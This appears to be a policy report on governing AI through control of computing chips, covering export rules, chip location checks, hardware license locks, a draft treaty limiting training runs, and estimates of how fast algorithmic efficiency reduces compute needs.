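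BIS proposed regular quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalized them when President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the order still showed that such reporting is workable. However, nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if an operator wanted to deceive the government.

Even this duty only required operators to notify the government. Ansari lists "compute licensing" among the measures ready to use, but his examples are reporting duties and the EU's extra obligations for models above 10^25 FLOP, neither of which requires permission to run a cluster. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. None of the three jurisdictions he surveys has an independent technical way to check the compute figures companies report.

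Operators still need land, building permits and electricity, which gives governments other chances to set terms. Governments have mostly used these chances to protect the grid. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires many new customers that draw 75 megawatts or more to install equipment that lets the grid operator cut their power in an emergency. Later that year, Ireland's energy regulator decided that new data centers must provide enough generation or storage to match their demand. The Texas equipment could stop a training run, but the law provides for its use when the grid is short of power, regardless of what the customer's computers are doing.

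Leasing federal land gave the government a better opportunity to control AI development. Days before leaving office in January 2025, Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to lease sites for very large AI data centers. The leases required clean power, security standards and cooperation with government evaluations of AI models. Trump revoked the order that July, before any data center could open under its terms. His own order offers faster federal permits and access to federal land to data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, and sets no conditions on the models.

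China has used its influence over data centers to decide which chips they contain. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips. The order was meant to help Chinese chipmakers, but it also shows how much a government can demand of data centers it funds.

Siting and power decisions could therefore delay almost any large AI project, but most of the officials who make them have no mandate to regulate AI. An American utility regulator would have a weak legal basis for refusing a connection because of the model a company planned to train. Legislators would have to make regulating AI a purpose of the law and set a standard for which clusters to allow.

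### A worldwide limit on training

The strictest detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The research group's leaders think that superintelligence, AI far smarter than humans at every mental task, would cause human extinction if companies built it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop development, possibly for decades, until governments were satisfied it was safe. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto decisions.

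The treaty would limit both training runs and the chips available for them:

| Activity | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training a new model with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
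| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the limit for new models. Training DeepSeek-R1, a much cheaper Chinese model, took about four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train anything near the current frontier.

The 16-chip rule is meant to make illegal training on hidden hardware very slow. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed on 16-bit numbers perform about 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second, so they would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The rule protects the lower limits less, since the same chips could break the limit on further training in six months and pass the monitoring threshold in 18 days. A developer could also link several small clusters, so the draft treats chips as one cluster if they share a building, have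 fast connections or work together on a task, and it also limits their total memory.

The coalition would first have to find existing chips. Scher and colleagues suggest combining sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data, intelligence and whistleblowers. They reject monitoring only new chips, even though these would soon outnumber old ones, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored. Countries would then move the chips to facilities where inspectors had continuous physical access. This would be far more intrusive than the November 2026 export rule, which starts at about 760 H100s.

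The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would let developers do more with the compute they were still allowed. Inspectors would interview researchers, and monitored training runs could use only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so monitoring them would be feasible. But these restrictions mean that even the most ambitious plan for controlling compute also needs power over the people who develop AI, including over what they may study.

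Scher and his co-authors acknowledge that the treaty would give up the American lead, could expose secrets to inspectors and might help authoritarian governments. They argue that racing toward superintelligence is more dangerous and would concentrate power even more. They also admit that the political will for the treaty does not exist. The plan is still useful for gauging how much control would be needed to stop frontier training everywhere rather than slow down one rival.

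### Checking where a chip is

Inspectors can count chips in a known building, but they cannot be everywhere. Delay-based location checks would let a chip show remotely that it was roughly where it should be. Suppose a license allows a chip to be used in Singapore. A trusted server there sends it a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. The time this takes sets a maximum distance:

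maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the answer arrives within 2 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 300 kilometers away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler or a busy network can delay the answer and make a chip seem farther away, but a smuggler can't make the signal travel faster than light, so a quick answer is good evidence that the chip is nearby.

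The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says this could locate a chip to within about 50 miles and requires only a software update. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up and maintaining the system, with a few dozen trusted servers around the world, would cost less than $1 million over several years. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s.

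A demonstration on willing owners' chips does not show that the method would work against smugglers. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could use an ordinary computer in Singapore to respond in place of a chip in Shanghai. Smugglers could also keep the chip offline, and the authorities would then know that it had stopped responding but not where it had gone. That would still help in a case like Megaspeed's, where Nvidia's count came up about 50,000 chips short, because officials might have noticed the problem months earlier. It would help much less with chips already in China, since their owners could refuse to install the update.

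### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster sponsored a House version, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Later that year, Huizenga tried to attach it to the annual defense bill through *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*.

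A House committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. By November 18, Congress was again considering adding it to the defense bill, which passes almost every year. The bill's final text was expected in December. This account comes from *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by an activist who says she has no legal training but quotes the committee's text at length.

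The March version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department could choose signal-based location checks or only periodic inspections. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are, because operators who know the date can hide evidence. Exporters would also have to report when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still where it should be, or when there were signs of tampering.

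Stronger mechanisms could take much longer. The department would have two years to study them and two more to require them, so they might not arrive until the end of 2030. It could also decide not to require them at all. The original bill gave the department 180 days for the basic requirement and one year for the study. Rehman suspects that the chip industry lobbied for the delay.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia had put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. But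 in December 2025 it announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers, so at least some of the necessary software seems to exist.

The bill is much weaker than Foster's first plan. In 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted to prevent chips from starting up without a valid license. The current text does not require a kill switch or any other mechanism that would interfere with a chip's operation. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that a draft also put off more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down remotely, until after a feasibility study. Washington would therefore know more about chips after they were sold, but if one went missing, it would still have to act through the buyer, the seller or the host government.

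### Recording what chips do

A government cannot tell from a chip's location alone whether the chip is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Cloud providers' billing records and measurements give some clues, but they don't cover companies that own their data centers. An H100 already counts the operations it performs, but its designers built the counters to find faults, and Ansari thinks anyone who controls the chip's internal software could easily manipulate them.

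Another method would let a developer prove how it had trained a model. During training, the developer would regularly save the model's parameters and record which data came next. An inspector could then rerun a short section and check that it produced the next saved version. This would take much less computing than repeating the whole run, and developers worried about leaks could have this done on a cluster that both sides trusted. But it would confirm only the run that the developer had declared. To rule out a secret run, inspectors would also have to account for how all the developer's other chips had been used.

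### Chips that need renewed permission

The most powerful proposals would let a government set conditions that last as long as the chip does. The chip would have an allowance of operations that it used up as it ran. An allowance of about 2.6 × 10^21 operations, for example, would keep one H100 running at full speed for 30 days. To get more, the chip would generate a new random number and send it to a licensing authority, which would return a signed permit containing that number. The chip would check the signature using a key built into its hardware. An old permit would not work because it would contain a different number.

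If the authority refused, the chip would stop or slow down. In one scheme that Ansari describes, it would drop to 1% of its normal performance. Intel has already sold processors with features that customers can unlock by paying, but securing such a lock against a government that has the chip in its own laboratory is much harder.

Designers have two main ideas for protecting the lock. One is to spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a circuit the chip needs to function. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors, they would take up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. The other is a *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee* (FlexHEG), a separate processor that sits with the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case and monitors all data going in and out. It could also enforce rules about training and destroy its secret keys if someone opened the case. A single case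 is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but one successful attack would defeat it, and checking all the traffic might slow the chip down.

Ansari rates these methods by how close they are to use, based on a review of published research rather than his own tests.

| Method | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Deployable now |
| Cloud billing records | Deployable now |
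| Power monitoring | Deployable now for finding large sites; near-term for identifying AI work |
| Location checks by software | Near-term: needs engineering but no fundamental research |
| Registry of chips and their owners | Near-term |
| Secure counting of operations on the chip | Needs research and development |
| Proof of how a model was trained | Needs research and development |
| FlexHEG | Needs research and development |
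| Chips that stop without a renewed license | Needs research and development |
| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

A government could inspect buildings and records now, and perhaps soon check chips' locations, but it could not yet enforce a limit on training automatically. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure counting, and that the new chips would then take four years to spread widely. If work started today, the system would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. By then China may depend much less on American chips, and American chips sold before the change would still not have the lock.

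Ansari argues that the lock can be imperfect as long as it makes cheating cost a company more than compliance and leaves evidence if a government tampers with its own chips. Even a well-equipped state would find it impractical to open and alter thousands of chips one by one. A weakness inserted during design or manufacturing is a bigger danger because it would affect every chip in the batch.

Foreign buyers have good reason to avoid a chip that another country can switch off. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, pointing to American calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. Confirmation of a kill switch would make Huawei's weaker chips more attractive in China and elsewhere. Some designs would require several governments to agree before anyone could shut down a chip.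 Buyers might find this easier to accept, but the United States could not use the switch on its own.

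## What control of chips gives a government over AI developers

Export controls have changed which chips foreign companies can buy and what they pay for them. It is much harder to find a developer that trained, tested or released a model differently because a government demanded it in return for chips. Control of computing power gives the United States a good deal of power to deny chips to Chinese developers, along with some visibility and some power to set conditions abroad. It gives the United States almost no power to direct developers anywhere, and at present it gives very little of any of these four powers over American developers.

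### Chinese developers and other foreign buyers

The United States can ration chips to individual companies as well as withhold them from a whole country. By May 11, 2026, Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs to companies with Chinese ties, and BIS had approved 879,868, or about a quarter. These figures come from a House committee report covered in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000 chips, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. Officials who can allow Tencent twice as many chips as Alibaba have some influence over which company gets ahead, although Beijing then kept most of the chips out of China.

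The Defense Department had identified all four companies as having ties to the Chinese military, and the H200 licenses exclude military users. A company can have such ties without being a military user under the rules, but the approvals suggest that BIS reads the exclusion narrowly.

American officials also learn from license applications who plans to use the chips, including some of the buyer's remote customers, but not what models those users plan to train.

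Unlike Washington, Beijing has some control over a company like DeepSeek, and computing power is one source of it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists compute allocation, security reviews, model registration and state contracts among the ways the Chinese government steers private developers. India may use public compute to gain a share in a company. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, describes reports that the Indian government could take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public support. Both governments can offer computing power to companies they can also regulate, which gives them a much stronger position than Washington has toward DeepSeek.

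American export controls affected how Chinese developers build models. DeepSeek found ways to use less memory and trained on synthetic data, according to *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), an article from the London think tank Chatham House. But Washington never asked for these changes and would have preferred that they not happen, which shows that a government can have a large effect on a company without being able to get what it wants from it.

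### What chip buyers have had to accept

Washington's most visible charge on chips is a 25% tariff. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would receive 25% of the value of H200 sales to China. The government taxes the chips when they enter the country, probably because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. It does so under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports for national security reasons. This is an odd use of the law, because chips bound for China enter the United States only to meet the conditions of their export licenses.

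The tariff covers two narrow groups of chips, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026):

| TPP | Memory speed | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 GB/s | Nvidia H200 |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 GB/s | AMD MI325X |

The H100 has the same TPP as the H200 but is not subject to the tariff because its memory is slower. The B200 is exempt because it is too powerful. The tariff is therefore, in effect, a fee on two products. It exempts chips for large American data centers, research, startups and several other domestic uses, but it applies to chips that pass through the United States on the way to foreign customers, including those in allied countries. If customs officials valued the chips at Nvidia's sale prices, the tariff on the $2.4 billion of H200s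 Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October 2026 would have been about $600 million.

A tariff makes chips more expensive but doesn't restrict how the buyer uses them. Most of the other H200 conditions concern the chip, the building or the people who may log in. The limit on transferring the weights of models trained on rented chips comes closest to regulating the developer's own work, since it could affect how a Chinese developer releases a model. There is no public sign that BIS has enforced this limit, and it has had little chance to apply because so few H200s are in China.

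The best example of a condition that worked is still the one placed on G42, the Emirati company that gave up Chinese equipment to get American technology. G42 changed its suppliers and partners, but there is no public evidence that it changed its models. The other known conditions have influenced where chips go, who may use them, what they cost and where buyers invest, but none is known to have made a developer train a model differently or run a safety test. This may be partly because Washington has rarely asked for either. Its published terms for the H200 don't require buyers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, so the record can't show whether a buyer would agree to.

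### Why American developers are different

Export controls leave more chips for American developers. If Nvidia can't sell an H200 in China, it can sell it in the United States, and export license terms forbid exports that would delay an American order. A bill called the GAIN AI Act would also require chip companies to offer their products to American businesses before exporting them to China. OpenAI benefits from these rules, so the government can't use them to threaten it.

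To gain a hold over OpenAI, the government would need power over who gets new chips, who may rent computing power or who may build and run a data center. Most uses of these powers would affect only future capacity. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly half of them for research and training. At 40% of full speed, that half could perform the computation used to train Grok 4 in about 17 days:

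5 × 10^26 ÷ (850,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.5 million seconds

In practice it would take longer, because the chips are in different places and researchers need many of them for experiments. But a company with this much hardware could keep training large models for years after the government stopped it from buying more. The main harm to the company would be falling behind its rivals. If they doubled their capacity every seven months, as the record for a single site has done, it would more than triple in a year. A government could use this pressure to slow down a future model, but it would have little effect on one that customers are already using.

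OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so a government order to their cloud providers could shut down running machines within hours. This is the strongest threat based on computing power, but it would also cut off the companies and public agencies that depend on the two developers' products. Such an order would not affect Google and Meta in the same way, because they own their data centers.

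In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted access to an American developer's models without using controls on chips. On June 12 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reported that the company disabled both models for everyone late that evening, presumably because it had no quick way to separate American users from foreign ones. The department later authorized access for specific trusted partners.

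According to The Cairo Review, the government believed that someone had found a way around the safeguards of Fable 5. Amazon's cloud division, which supplies Anthropic with computing power, had reportedly alerted officials, though as far as is publicly known it did not learn of the problem by watching how Anthropic used Amazon's machines. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. The department applied export control law to the models rather than to chips. This had an immediate result, whereas a ban on new chip purchases would have left both models running.

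### What a threat is worth

An invented example can show how much a developer would give up to keep its supply of chips. Suppose a government demands that a company delay each new model for safety tests, and threatens to block its next order of chips if it refuses. Losing the chips would cost the company $20 billion. The company thinks there is a 10% chance that the government would really block the order. Defying the government therefore has an expected cost of $2 billion, and a company that cares only about expected costs will accept the tests if they cost less than that. In general:

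most the company will accept = loss from refusal × chance that the government really refuses

The table shows how this limit changes. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | Loss | Chance of refusal | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threat | $20 billion | 10% | $2 billion |
| Substitute chips halve the loss | $10 billion | 10% | $1 billion |
| The threat becomes more believable | $20 billion | 50% | $10 billion |
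| The government might refuse even after the company complies (4% chance) | $20 billion | 10%, reduced to 4% by complying | $1.2 billion |

A company that accepts the government's demand wants to be sure of getting the chips. In the last row, complying lowers the chance of being refused them by only six percentage points, so it is worth $1.2 billion to the company (6% of $20 billion). An unpredictable government therefore has less leverage from its threats, even if companies fear it.

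The example is simplified. A company that might go bankrupt would pay more than the expected cost to avoid the risk, and it might resist a cheap demand because it expected more to follow. Still, the calculation helps explain why control of the same chips gives Washington more leverage over some companies than others.

Losing access to American chips is expensive for a Chinese developer because Huawei can't make nearly enough replacements. Rented and smuggled chips have reduced that loss, and the November 2026 rule was meant to take away much of the rented supply. OpenAI could lose far more, but it has little reason to expect Washington to cut off its chips while Washington wants American companies to stay ahead. If a cutoff would cost OpenAI $200 billion and had a 0.5% chance of happening, OpenAI would accept terms costing at most $1 billion to avoid it. A government that wants more from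 its own developers has to make the threat more believable or use a different threat.

### Governing the developers directly

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over how the military could use Claude, the model Anthropic already supplied for classified work. Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon reportedly pushed back. The Pentagon's ordinary leverage came from being a large customer. Cutting off Anthropic's chips would have been a poor way to settle the dispute, because it would have made the models the military wanted to use worse.

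Washington has since gained more influence over how developers test and release models. A June 2026 executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order made this voluntary and rejected a licensing system, but several AI executives reportedly came to believe that the government expected early access. In October, Conner (2026) described the result in *The Many Open Questions* as a de facto licensing system whose framework the administration had not published.

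The administration still presents this as cooperation. When the White House announced another executive order and an accord with the industry in September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). By December, a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. These requests concern testing and release and don't depend on control of chips.

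Three bills would put such arrangements into law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December. The table draws on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Bill | Who evaluates the models | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Blocking dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
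| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Binding standards, blocked releases and limits on development |

The SAFE AI Act would come closest to letting the government direct AI developers. Under the act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, could make developers keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is one such input, so officials could presumably limit how much a company used for training. The developer would have a legal duty to comply, and evaluators inside the company would check that it did. An official with that access could find out what a training run was for, which a cloud provider's billing records don't show.

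The draft's biggest weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to stop development or release. The bills would also be hard to enforce against a developer in China, because it would not admit American evaluators and could publish its weights for anyone to download. Chip controls can at least make it harder for that developer to train its next model.

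### Why a government might not carry out its threat

American officials have much clearer legal authority over chip exports than over domestic chip sales. The 2018 export control law gave them enough authority for the November 2026 rule, as Johnson reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), but it doesn't let them stop Nvidia from selling chips to an American company for use in Texas. The Defense Production Act lets a president allocate scarce materials for national defense, but using it to make a developer change its models would require a very broad reading of the law, which courts might reject.

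The June order to Anthropic depends on whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question into its American model and gets an answer. The law is unclear on this, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. If a court decided that nothing had been exported, the Commerce Department would lose much of its basis for controlling access to models over the internet, while a ruling for the department would give officials a powerful way to stop American developers without a new law from Congress.

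The Constitution limits what officials can do to companies and their property. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The government must also pay for property it takes. Seizing a running data center would probably raise this issue more directly than denying a permit for a new one, which is another reason a domestic policy would tend to focus on future capacity.

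Monitoring chips also raises privacy questions. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) compares such monitoring to the FBI's 2016 attempt to make Apple help unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple fought the demand, and the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before the court heard the dispute, so the case never settled whether the government could force a company to give such help. The paper nevertheless expects developers to cooperate with checks on compute, because they had already made voluntary safety commitments and OpenAI's chief executive had called for an international agency to verify compute.

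Developers have been less cooperative about binding rules. In October 2026, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. Anthropic presents itself as the safety-minded developer, so its rivals are unlikely to lobby for much stricter terms.

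The government also has a financial interest in the industry's growth. It collects a tariff on some chips, has taken a stake in Intel and has reportedly discussed receiving 5% of OpenAI. It exempted large American data centers from the chip tariff, which suggests it did not want to raise the cost of building them. Kalash warns that a government with a stake in an AI company may be less willing to investigate it or make it pay for the harm its products cause. The same reasoning applies to restricting chips, since blocking OpenAI's supply would slow investment that the government wants and reduce the value of any shares it held in the company.

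China can also penalize a refusal. Its October 2025 restrictions on rare earths and magnets covered even foreign products with traces of Chinese material. Baskaran (2025), in *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, wrote that they increased Beijing's leverage before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping and threatened semiconductor supplies. The restrictions resemble the American rule that covers foreign chips made with American technology. Each country can claim authority over goods made elsewhere because it supplies something the maker can't easily replace.

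China used export controls on a smaller scale in June 2026, after the Pentagon added companies to its list of firms tied to the Chinese military. The controls covered ten American companies, including the rare earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in 'calibrated' response* (Kok, 2026) described the move as tit-for-tat. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* called it largely symbolic for magnet exports but said it could delay American efforts to build an independent supply. After the remote access rule in November, China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

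Fear of retaliation seems to have affected American decisions. Several agencies wanted to put Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips, on the Entity List. According to sources cited in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had spent a year undoing efforts to hold the company accountable because he worried about escalating the trade war. The New York Times reported that Under Secretary Kessler had stopped an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened. The Commerce Department had not added any companies to the Entity List in more than a year.

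The dispute became public in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, the State and Defense Departments and the US Trade Representative had for months favored listing Megaspeed, but that Commerce "has the pen". Catalini and Rugaber (2026), in *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, called this an unusually public rebuke. Axios's sources said Bessent had already confronted Lutnick at a White House meeting, but the Commerce Department denied it.

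Bessent also said that Trump had made clear that China should get no Nvidia chips "above H100s", but the government had been approving sales of the better H200 since the start of the year. A week later, after the new rule on remote access, Bessent said that the right restrictions were in place. A Chinese buyer could reasonably conclude that it might not get its chips even if it met the published conditions, as in the last row of the bargaining table. Companies also have less reason to believe a government's threats when the department in charge resists them.

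### Are chips worth bargaining with?

Chatham House argues that Washington relies too heavily on chips, whether it withholds or trades them. Smuggling weakens the threat to withhold chips, and better methods let developers do more with the hardware they have. The value of AI also depends increasingly on how widely people use it, and small, cheap models can be enough for many jobs. Chatham House also says Washington's policy changes have made it hard for allies such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan.

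The argument about policy changes is convincing, since a supplier that keeps changing its terms will struggle to get lasting promises in return. The argument about widespread use is weaker. Serving a model to hundreds of millions of people takes many chips, even if each answer takes little computing power, so a chip shortage would also limit how widely a country could deploy its models. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing resources.

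The best case for bargaining with chips is that data centers need newer ones every few years to remain competitive, so the supplier can ask for something in return each time. No country besides the United States can yet offer similar chips in large numbers. An Emirati buyer such as G42 also has reason to believe that Washington will sell if the buyer agrees to its terms and refuse otherwise, because Washington wants the sale but could do without it. If the United States wanted foreign developers to accept safety tests in return for chips, a country like the Emirates would be a good place to start.

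China is a much harder case. The United States can hardly make a credible offer of chips it considers too dangerous to sell, and once it sells them for a 25% fee, its threat to withhold them becomes less believable. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill introduced in December 2025, would make the offer even less credible by requiring 30 days' notice to Congress before BIS could license advanced chips for China. The Chinese government has also been willing to turn chips away to help its own industry. When the two governments suspended some of their controls in late 2025, the United States got relief from Chinese restrictions on rare earths but no change in how Chinese companies build AI.

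Chatham House recommends that a government work with allies to limit training compute, check who uses frontier models through the cloud, and restrict which queries a model may answer, at what scale and for whom. Together, these controls would be harder for a developer to get around than a chip ban alone. But restricting queries would mean regulating the AI service itself, so a government would need authority over the company running it.

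## How fast the computing power needed for a given capability falls

Chip controls limit how many operations a developer can perform, but researchers find better algorithms and training data every year, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model. *Algorithmic efficiency* is the capability gained per unit of training compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A limit on compute could hold a developer back for several years at the slow end of that range, but for less than a year at the fast end.

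### Working out the wait

Researchers usually express an efficiency gain as a multiplier. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the operations, the gain is 3×. Multiplying the operations in a training run by the gain gives the run's *effective compute*:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

If a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP using methods three times as efficient as those of 2024, the run's effective compute is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount needed to train an equally good model with 2024 methods. Better methods let a developer train an equally good model on fewer chips, or a better model on the same chips.

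Suppose efficiency grows by a factor g each year. A capability that takes C₀ operations today will take this many after t years:

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

To find when it falls to some limit C*, set C₀ / g^t equal to C* and solve for t:

t = ln(C₀ / C*) / ln g

A developer with 760 H100s, the number at which the November 2026 rule on remote access begins to apply, can perform 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP today needs about 43 times that much. If efficiency grows by 3× a year, the developer has to wait ln 43 ÷ ln 3, or about 3.4 years, before it can train an equally capable model in 90 days. The table gives the wait at other rates, and for a model that needs as much compute as Grok 4.

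| Yearly efficiency gain | Time for the compute needed to halve | Wait for a 10^26 FLOP model | Wait for a 5 × 10^26 FLOP model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 5.4 years | 7.8 years |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 3.4 years | 4.9 years |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 1.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 20× | 2.8 months | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |
| 60× | 2.0 months | 0.9 years | 1.3 years |

If a model needs five times as much compute, the wait grows by only a year and a half when the compute needed falls 3× a year, and by about eight months when it falls 10× a year. The yearly rate matters more, and it is very uncertain. The formula also assumes the same rate every year and for models of every size, and it counts only the final training run, not the experiments before it.

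### How researchers estimate the rate

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 evaluations of how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, and fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. They found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. The conference version of the paper gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time, equivalent to a yearly reduction of between about 1.5× and 64×.

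*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares the training compute of 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Methods that spread across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5× a year.

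*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found a rate of about 3× a year, based on the cost of running various models on the same benchmarks. The price of a given score had been falling by 5× to 10× a year, partly because chips got cheaper and partly because companies cut their profit margins. To remove the effect of margins, the researchers used only open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep prices near cost. They then divided out the improvement in hardware, which left about 3×. For one test of graduate-level science, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a figure of 3.22×, with a 90% interval of 1.54× to 6.75×.

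This rate is for inference and may differ from the rate for training. Developers often train a small model on far more data than would be most efficient, because a small model is cheaper to run. That lowers the price of an answer without lowering the compute used in training.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They assumed that the score depends on training compute as follows:

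capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since each generation comes in several sizes that share the same methods. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would require multiplying compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, so efficiency grew by about 6× a year.

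The estimate depends heavily on which Llama models are used to estimate k. The Llama 2 models alone give 4× a year, the Llama 3.1 models give 20×, and the full range is 1× (no progress) to 50×. When the same researchers tracked the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9×.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also wrote the draft treaty to limit training worldwide. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For each of several capability levels, it finds the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, then fits a line to them to estimate how fast the compute needed fell. The median rate across the levels was 16× a year. A mean weighted by the author's judgment was about 60×.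 The author forecast a rate of 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

Rapid progress in efficiency strengthens MIRI's case for strict limits. But *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research group Forethought, points out that MIRI's treaty had assumed gains of only 3× a year. The new analysis presents the higher figure as a surprise.

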